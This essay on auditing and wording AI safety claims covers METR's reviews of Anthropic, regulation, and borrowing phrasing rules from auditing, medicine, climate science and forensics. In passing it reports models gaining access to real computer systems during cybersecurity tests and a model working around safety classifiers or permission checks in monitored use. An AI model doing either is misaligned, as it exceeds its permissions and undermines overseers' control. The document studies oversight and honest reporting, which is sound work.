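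The levels mainly describe how far an auditor can trust the evidence about a company. Even a company that hides nothing may use a test that measures the wrong thing, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own criteria and check construct validity. They argue that an audit should state the assumptions its findings depend on and expire automatically when one no longer holds. The obvious assumption to state for METR's October judgement would be that the models' abilities remain limited.

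METR's access has varied between reviews. For its October review, which it described as "relatively lightweight", METR used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Even so, examples that were missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted.

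*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that such ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

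Gyges was responding to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply endorse what Anthropic writes, but they don't resolve the objection about authority. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

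### Laws and commitments

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring validation. Developers that sign it commit to evaluations whose results are sound in the test setting (internal validity) and a good guide to behaviour elsewhere (external validity). The results must also be reproducible, and testers must try to draw out the model's abilities at least as effectively as realistic attackers would. Developers must also involve independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

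California's SB 53, passed in 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that honestly concluded from weak tests that its model posed little risk might therefore comply, especially if it described the weaknesses. The FTC, by contrast, expects advertisers to have adequate evidence before they make a claim.

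Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must form an internal safety team by the same date and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee at each company review compliance by then.

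These commitments implement a September agreement with the White House that Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, so hiring auditors is not evidence that any model is safe. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors can see and publish.

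### Secrecy, speed and cost

Companies have real reasons to keep some evidence secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it could not discuss.

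This is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from an auditor. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. A company could show particularly sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises. Readers would then have to rely on the auditors' judgement, so the auditors' independence would matter more. In METR's assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another auditor might have reached a different view.

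Searching for incidents quickly can make the results less reliable. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes this choice to the volume of material and a wish to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found the set in August while preparing transcripts requested by METR, an outside reviewer, so the request exposed the gap in coverage before METR gave any opinion.

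Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This result is stronger than the first search's because the four known incidents served as positive controls. But there were only four, all from exercises by the same evaluation partner, so the search might be less reliable for incidents that look different.

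## How should the strength of a safety claim be worded?

A company making a safety claim should state what it tested, how often the system failed and where the result applies. Cautious adjectives are a poor substitute for these details, because readers often treat cautious and confident phrases alike. Auditors, medical reviewers, climate scientists and forensic examiners already have rules for matching their wording to the evidence, and AI companies could borrow from all of them.

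### Positive and negative conclusions in auditing

Accountants sometimes check things other than financial accounts, such as a company's statement about its environmental performance. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, gives the rules for this work in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). For "reasonable assurance", the accountant gathers enough evidence for a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied" with a law. For "limited assurance", the accountant does less work and gives a negative conclusion, such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity broke the law. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes in *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* that even reasonable assurance is never absolute.

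A safety test without failures usually supports only the claim that no failures were found. The company that sells the suicide-risk filter can say that it found no misses among its 500 test messages. It would need much more evidence to say that the filter detects people at risk.

Readers could easily mistake "we found nothing wrong" for "nothing is wrong". A limited-assurance report must therefore describe the work done and state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a fuller investigation would give. The IAASB also warns that vague phrases can mislead, for example when an accountant claims to have worked "by reference to" the standard. AI companies that call their tests "aligned with" a framework create the same doubt about whether they followed it.

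If a client chooses the procedures and the accountant only carries them out, the accountant reports the findings without a conclusion. The accountant must not misuse the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" in the report. A laboratory that runs the filter company's own test suite is in a similar position. It can confirm that the filter caught 500 of 500 messages, but the company shouldn't advertise this as an independent safety audit.

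Hedging also can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing. Under the auditing standard, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. If a bias test really measures reasoning ability, its results don't support a conclusion about bias, even one qualified with "based on limited testing".

### "Probably" and "may" in medical evidence

GRADE is a method for rating the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) suggests wording for each rating. If reviewers have high-certainty evidence that vitamin D reduces falls, they write that it "reduces" falls. With moderate certainty they write "probably reduces", with low certainty "may reduce", and with very low certainty that "the evidence is very uncertain".

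The claim that a treatment "probably" reduces falls "slightly" uses separate words for the strength of the evidence and the size of the effect. AI companies often use one word for both, so a reader can't tell whether "significantly safer" means a large improvement or strong evidence of a small one.

Reviewers lower their certainty in a finding when the studies included few patients, but also when the studies were badly run, disagreed with one another, or involved patients and outcomes unlike the ones that matter. By the same reasoning, a test on a million synthetic prompts might justify only the word "may" in a claim about real users.

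GRADE's wording needs some changes before it suits safety claims. Reviewers judge the size of an effect from the best estimate and consider the width of the confidence interval when they rate certainty. After a test with no failures, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero, so "The filter may miss almost nobody" would follow the template. But that wording omits the upper bound on the failure rate, which a cautious customer needs most.

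Words for size also express a judgement. Santesso and colleagues give an example in which one test misses 20 more of every 1,000 women with cervical lesions than another, and they word this as "probably miss slightly more women". Some patients would not call that difference slight. Giving the count as well lets readers decide for themselves.

The evidence behind the template mostly concerns which wording specialists find acceptable. Santesso and colleagues analysed survey answers from 91 people, most of whom worked on methods for reviews or guidelines. About half (52%) rejected "likely" as a word for low-certainty evidence, and some objected that "may" could also mean "may not". The survey didn't test whether patients understood the words.

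### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, separates how probable something is from how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines a likelihood scale by probability, in which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Confidence is not a probability, but a rating from "very low" to "very high" based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees.

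AI companies' risk reports use similar words. In August 2026, Anthropic called severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely". On the IPCC's scale, that could mean a probability of up to 10%, which would be alarming for something that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't have to use the IPCC's scale and may have meant a much lower probability, so a number or range would be clearer.

A safety claim needs to state confidence separately from the level of risk, because a single word such as "low" can't express both. METR's reviewers, for example, agreed that the risk was probably low but found the report's evidence inadequate. The IPCC goes further and generally expects high confidence in a finding before it is given a likelihood.

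Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise against assigning a confidence level to an ambiguous quantity. "Harmful response rate" is ambiguous, because graders from five benchmarks gave rates from 12% to 97% for the same set of responses. A company has to choose and publish a definition of harm before it can say how confident it is in the rate.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that the IPCC's authors applied the two scales inconsistently and that the differences between them remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. The IPCC's partial remedy is a "traceable account", a written explanation of how its authors got from the evidence to the finding. AI companies could publish one with each major conclusion.

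### Phrases that forensic examiners may not use

The US Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) limits what its fingerprint examiners may say in court. They may conclude that two prints came from the same source or from different sources, or that the comparison was inconclusive. They may not claim 100% certainty or a zero error rate, and may claim "reasonable scientific certainty" only if a judge or the law requires it. They may give a numerical probability only if they have relevant data.

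Examiners are also not allowed to cite the number of examinations they have done as a direct measure of a conclusion's accuracy, although they may cite it to describe their experience. The same rule would suit AI products. If a company reports that "our filter has processed 50 million conversations", readers learn how widely the filter is used, but they can't tell how many people at risk it missed unless someone has checked for missed cases.

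Bans like these can still let an approved phrase overstate the evidence. The permitted phrase "source identification" means that the examiner considers the chance of a different source "so small that it is negligible". According to Forensic Resources' *Uniform language for testimony and reporting for fingerprints*, an earlier version of the rules banned several overstatements but still went beyond what the data support. An AI standard that replaced "safe" with an official term such as "source-approved safe" would have the same weakness. It is better to require that each safety claim include the data behind it.

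### How readers understand cautious words

Cautious wording made no difference to mock jurors' verdicts in an experiment on firearms evidence, described in an Illinois court opinion that Stetson University (2025) quotes. Some jurors heard that marks on a bullet were "consistent with" the defendant's gun, while others heard a definite identification.

Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, found that jurors returned clearly fewer guilty verdicts only when the examiner used the most limited phrase tested, "cannot exclude the defendant's gun". Cross-examination made no difference. If customers read advertisements in a similar way, changing "detects" to "is designed to detect" will do little to correct their impression.

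Probability words can also mislead readers. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. Fordham University reports that in a study across 24 countries, most readers of an IPCC sentence took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 70%, although the IPCC meant more than 90%. Readers also tended to overestimate the probabilities that the IPCC meant to be low. A company that truthfully calls a failure "very unlikely" may therefore worry its readers more than if it had stated the probability as a number.

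Numbers help, but most readers in the same study still misread the terms. The share who interpreted them as the IPCC intended rose from 27% to 40% when they saw the numerical ranges, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

A safety claim that uses a word such as "likely" should give the probability range next to it. Wintle, Fraser and Wills observe in *Verbal Probabilities* that readers often ignore a separate guide to what the words mean. The psychologist Budescu (2016), who has studied the IPCC's wording, proposed wording such as "Likely (65%–75%)", with a narrower range than the standard one if the data allow it.

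The choice between "unlikely" and "a small probability" matters too. In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that people perceived less scientific consensus behind outcomes described with negative terms such as "unlikely" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). "There is a small probability, about 1%, that the model will do this" is probably better wording for a safety report, and it also keeps readers aware of the possible harm.

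### A proposed set of claims

Policymakers should ask what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match, according to Stanford HAI's guide to claims about AI. The scheme below turns the last question into rules for wording. It is our own proposal, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Level of claim | Evidence required | Model sentence | Words it does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
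| Hazard tested | A published list of hazards, tests that ran, and a grader that looks for the failure | "Our suite tests 17 of the 20 kinds of at-risk message on our list. It does not test the other three." | "Detects", "covers all risks" |
| No failures seen | Exact counts, the trial unit and a positive control | "The filter missed none of our 500 test messages, which are 50 scenarios in 10 wordings each. An older filter with a known fault missed 60." | "100% detection", "never misses", "eliminates" |
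| No worse than the earlier version | The same tests on both versions, and a margin set in advance | "On our 1,000 items, the failure rate changed by between −1.1 and +0.7 points (95% interval). Our margin was +1 point." | "Safe", "no change", "improved" |
| Failure rate below a bound | Enough independent trials, and a reason to think they represent the inputs named | "For scenarios like our 50, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 5.8%." | "Rare in real use", "negligible" |
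| Agrees with a reference standard | Independent judgements of both flagged and unflagged cases from the intended users | "The filter flagged 80 of the 100 people whom clinicians judged at risk, and 495 of the 9,900 others." | "Validated" or "accurate" without details |
| Predicted real use | Forecasts fixed before anyone saw the outcomes, and a comparison with a simple baseline | "For 11 of 20 behaviours, our forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was." | "Proven in the real world" |
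| Outcomes improved | A comparison, ideally randomised, of people with and without the system | "We randomly assigned 10,000 people to each group. Within a year, 30 with the filter and 50 without it needed emergency care for self-harm." | "Eliminates", "safe for everyone" |

The sentence about forecasts uses OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4, and the other sentences use invented figures. OpenAI could have written a more flattering sentence by citing only its forecast for lying about tools, which was almost exactly right. A company that makes 20 forecasts should report how all 20 turned out.

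None of these levels is enough by itself to justify calling a system "safe". That also requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and a test provides only a measurement. A company can state its judgement openly so that customers who disagree know what to dispute. For example, it could write, "We consider this miss rate acceptable for a filter that adds a helpline number to a chat, because the chat continues as usual when the filter misses someone."

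A safety claim can use the word "validated" if it includes enough detail for someone to check it, as in "validated against clinicians' judgements on one chat service, for showing a helpline number". "Eliminates" is never acceptable, because it means the failure rate is zero.

### Why the levels are not a ranking

The levels have names instead of numbers so that a company can't advertise a "Level 7 product". A claim near the bottom of the table doesn't include all the claims above it. For example, an outcome trial might find that the filter reduced self-harm among adults. If no children took part, the trial supports no conclusion about them. It may also have been too small to reveal a rare harm to adults. A coverage audit could expose the gap for children before anyone ran a trial.

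A bad product can also get a good result at one level. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations is dangerous even if the company correctly forecast that rate.

Most useful claims need several levels of evidence. To sell the current filter to a student counselling service, the company would need to show that the filter agrees with a reference standard among students. If it ran that study on an earlier version, it would also need evidence that the current version is no worse. To claim that the filter prevents harm, it would need evidence about outcomes as well.

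For catastrophic risks, a company cannot reach some levels, such as improved outcomes. It can still test the hazard, check the tests with positive controls and give a bound for attacks like those it tried. It then has to keep its wording to those levels, even if it would like to say that its safeguards prevent such attacks.

A company can also make claims of different strengths about different hazards. The IAASB allows accountants to give separate conclusions, with different levels of assurance, on different parts of a subject. In a system card, a company could likewise report that a model's failure rate on one hazard is below a bound and that testing for another has only begun. A single sentence about the model's "overall safety" would hide that difference.

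### The filter's advertisement, rewritten

The original advertisement read "100% detection, clinically validated". The field study supports something like this, with ExampleChat as the invented name of the service:

"In 10,000 conversations on ExampleChat, each with a different person, Filter 2.0 flagged 80 of the 100 people whom clinicians judged at risk of suicide (95% interval 71–87%). It missed the other 20 and flagged 495 of the 9,900 people not judged at risk, so about six in seven flags were false alarms. We have not tested it on other services or measured whether it reduces self-harm."

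If the company has room for only one line, it could write: "Flagged 80 of 100 people at risk on ExampleChat and missed 20. Most flags were false alarms." This includes the three facts a customer is most likely to regret not knowing.

The advertisement reports both the people flagged and the people missed because framing affects how readers interpret a number. Mastrandrea and colleagues note, for example, that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and they suggest that authors consider reporting both figures.

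The interval of 71–87% accounts for chance in which at-risk people were in the study, but not for differences between ExampleChat and another service. In GRADE's language, the company might write that the filter "probably" flags about 80% of people at risk on ExampleChat and "may" do so on similar services, but only after assessing the study for bias and the other weaknesses that GRADE covers.

The company could still publish the result of its 500-message suite in its technical documents, but it should not display that result more prominently than the field study's. A customer who sees "500 out of 500" first and "80 out of 100" in a footnote will probably remember the suite result when they should remember the field result.

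### Two system-card sentences, rewritten

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a sentence about the bias test BBQ that ends with the statement that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". This is the claim that Moshood and colleagues contradicted with a response that listed ethnic slurs. A version that stays with the test would be:

"Claude Opus 4.8 gave a stereotyped answer to *x* of BBQ's *N* ambiguous questions. This result does not show how often the model produces stereotyped text in conversations."

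Anthropic would fill in *x* and *N*. The new sentence is less impressive, but a list of slurs would no longer contradict it. To make the broader claim, Anthropic would need a sample of real conversations and a grader for unfair text.

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a much better statement to begin with, the one about safety classifiers and permission checks that the model worked around in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A fuller version might be:

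"Between these dates, we monitored *N* completions from *M* tasks in internal use. Reviewers confirmed that the model worked around a safety classifier or permission check in *x* completions, across *y* tasks. Our monitor caught *c* of the *d* examples we planted."

The number of tasks matters because an agent can produce many completions in one task. If each task takes 200 completions and the model works around a check in 0.01% of completions at random, it does so at least once in about 2% of tasks. If most of the cases come from a few tasks, the share of affected tasks is much lower. The planted examples are positive controls for the monitor.

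### What should accompany a claim

A short claim should link to a fuller record. The entries here describe the invented field study, with some details added:

| Item | Entry for the filter |
|---|---|
| Version | Filter 2.0, at its default threshold |
| Conditions | Text conversations with adults on ExampleChat, in English, from March to May |
| Trial unit | One person, judged on one whole conversation |
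| Counts | 80 of 100 people at risk flagged, and 495 of 9,900 others |
| Grader | Two clinicians per conversation, who could not see the flags, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Margin | None, because the claim does not compare versions |
| Who tested | The company ran the study and paid the clinicians |
| When the claim lapses | After 12 months, or sooner if the filter, its threshold or the service's users change |

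The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) suggests warning readers that an evaluation of past controls may not apply to future periods, because conditions can change. AI products change faster than most controls that accountants check. If a company has made a safety claim about version 2.0 of its filter and then releases version 2.1, it has to withdraw the claim or show that the new version is not worse than 2.0 by more than a stated margin.

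Readers need to know who did the testing, but they may give that information too much weight. The National Institute of Justice, a US research agency, describes an experiment in which a forensic scientist's experience appeared to influence jurors more than the method's scientific validation did. A famous laboratory's name on a safety report might influence customers in the same way, even if the laboratory's test measures the wrong thing.

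Current reporting is far from this standard. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as a setting that controls the model's output. Missing details make errors harder to find, though they don't make a result wrong.

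In the collection, 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Cases with several reports are a small and possibly unusual part of the collection, and the results cover AI benchmarks in general. Still, these findings are a good reason to state who ran a test and under which conditions.

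Reuel and colleagues also trace each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is the model's accuracy on one part of the MATH-500 benchmark. They accept partly completed records because a demanding form might discourage companies. That is sensible for a public database, but a safety claim in an advertisement should meet a higher standard. A company shouldn't publish a percentage if it can't supply the counts behind it.

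### Will anyone read the qualifications?

Many people won't read the qualifications, and the experiments with jurors and climate reports suggest that some who do will misunderstand them. This is a strong objection to footnotes and subtle differences in wording, but a weaker one to the model sentences, which put the failures in the main claim. Someone who reads only "flagged 80 of 100 people at risk and missed 20" has already read the most important qualification.

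A hospital's purchasing team, a regulator or a journalist can use the fuller record to check the short claim on behalf of people who never read it. Similarly, under the auditing standard, an accountant who uses a symbol to show assurance must also make the written report readily available, for example by linking the symbol to it.

No published experiment has tested these sentences on customers. A company or regulator could test them cheaply by showing people different versions of an advertisement and asking how many of 100 people at risk they expect the filter to catch. If most people who read the new version still answer "all of them", its wording needs more work.

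### Will companies game the levels?

Companies will probably try to give a misleading impression while using the template sentences correctly. A company could publish a short list of hazards and test all of them, choose a generous margin, or compare its filter with clinicians on easy cases.

The required details let a reader spot some of these tricks, such as a list with only five hazards or a margin of three points, and a competitor can point them out. Other tricks can't be detected from the published claim. If a company runs ten studies and reports only the best one, every number in the report may still be correct. Registering studies in advance would help, as would an outside auditor who can see the unpublished results.

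Companies can game safety claims more easily when no scheme governs the wording. "Clinically validated" can mean almost anything, so a company that uses the phrase has little need to manipulate a study. A company that has to publish counts must at least run a study that produces the counts it wants, and someone else can try to repeat that study.

### Does the market punish candour?

A filter that "missed 20 of 100 people" looks worse than a competitor's filter with "100% detection", even if the competitor's would have missed 40 of the same people. Some research supports the worry that candid claims look weaker. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, found that people perceive wide prediction intervals as less certain, although they are more likely to contain the true value. A company that honestly reports a detection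 rate of 71–87% may therefore seem less sure of its product than one that reports 80% with no interval.

That research concerns climate forecasts, and its participants were not choosing a product. No one knows how much business, if any, an AI company would lose by being candid. Any loss is probably largest when only one company is candid, so the best remedy is to apply the same rules to every seller. A hospital can require all bidders to report sensitivity, specificity and the trial unit in the same form. Regulators can act against the competitor's "100%" claim, as the FTC did against Workado's "98%" claim.

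Candid claims also last longer, because a single miss refutes "100% detection" but not "flagged 80 of 100". A company that reports 80 of 100 can advertise a better figure for its next version, which it couldn't do if it had already claimed 100%.
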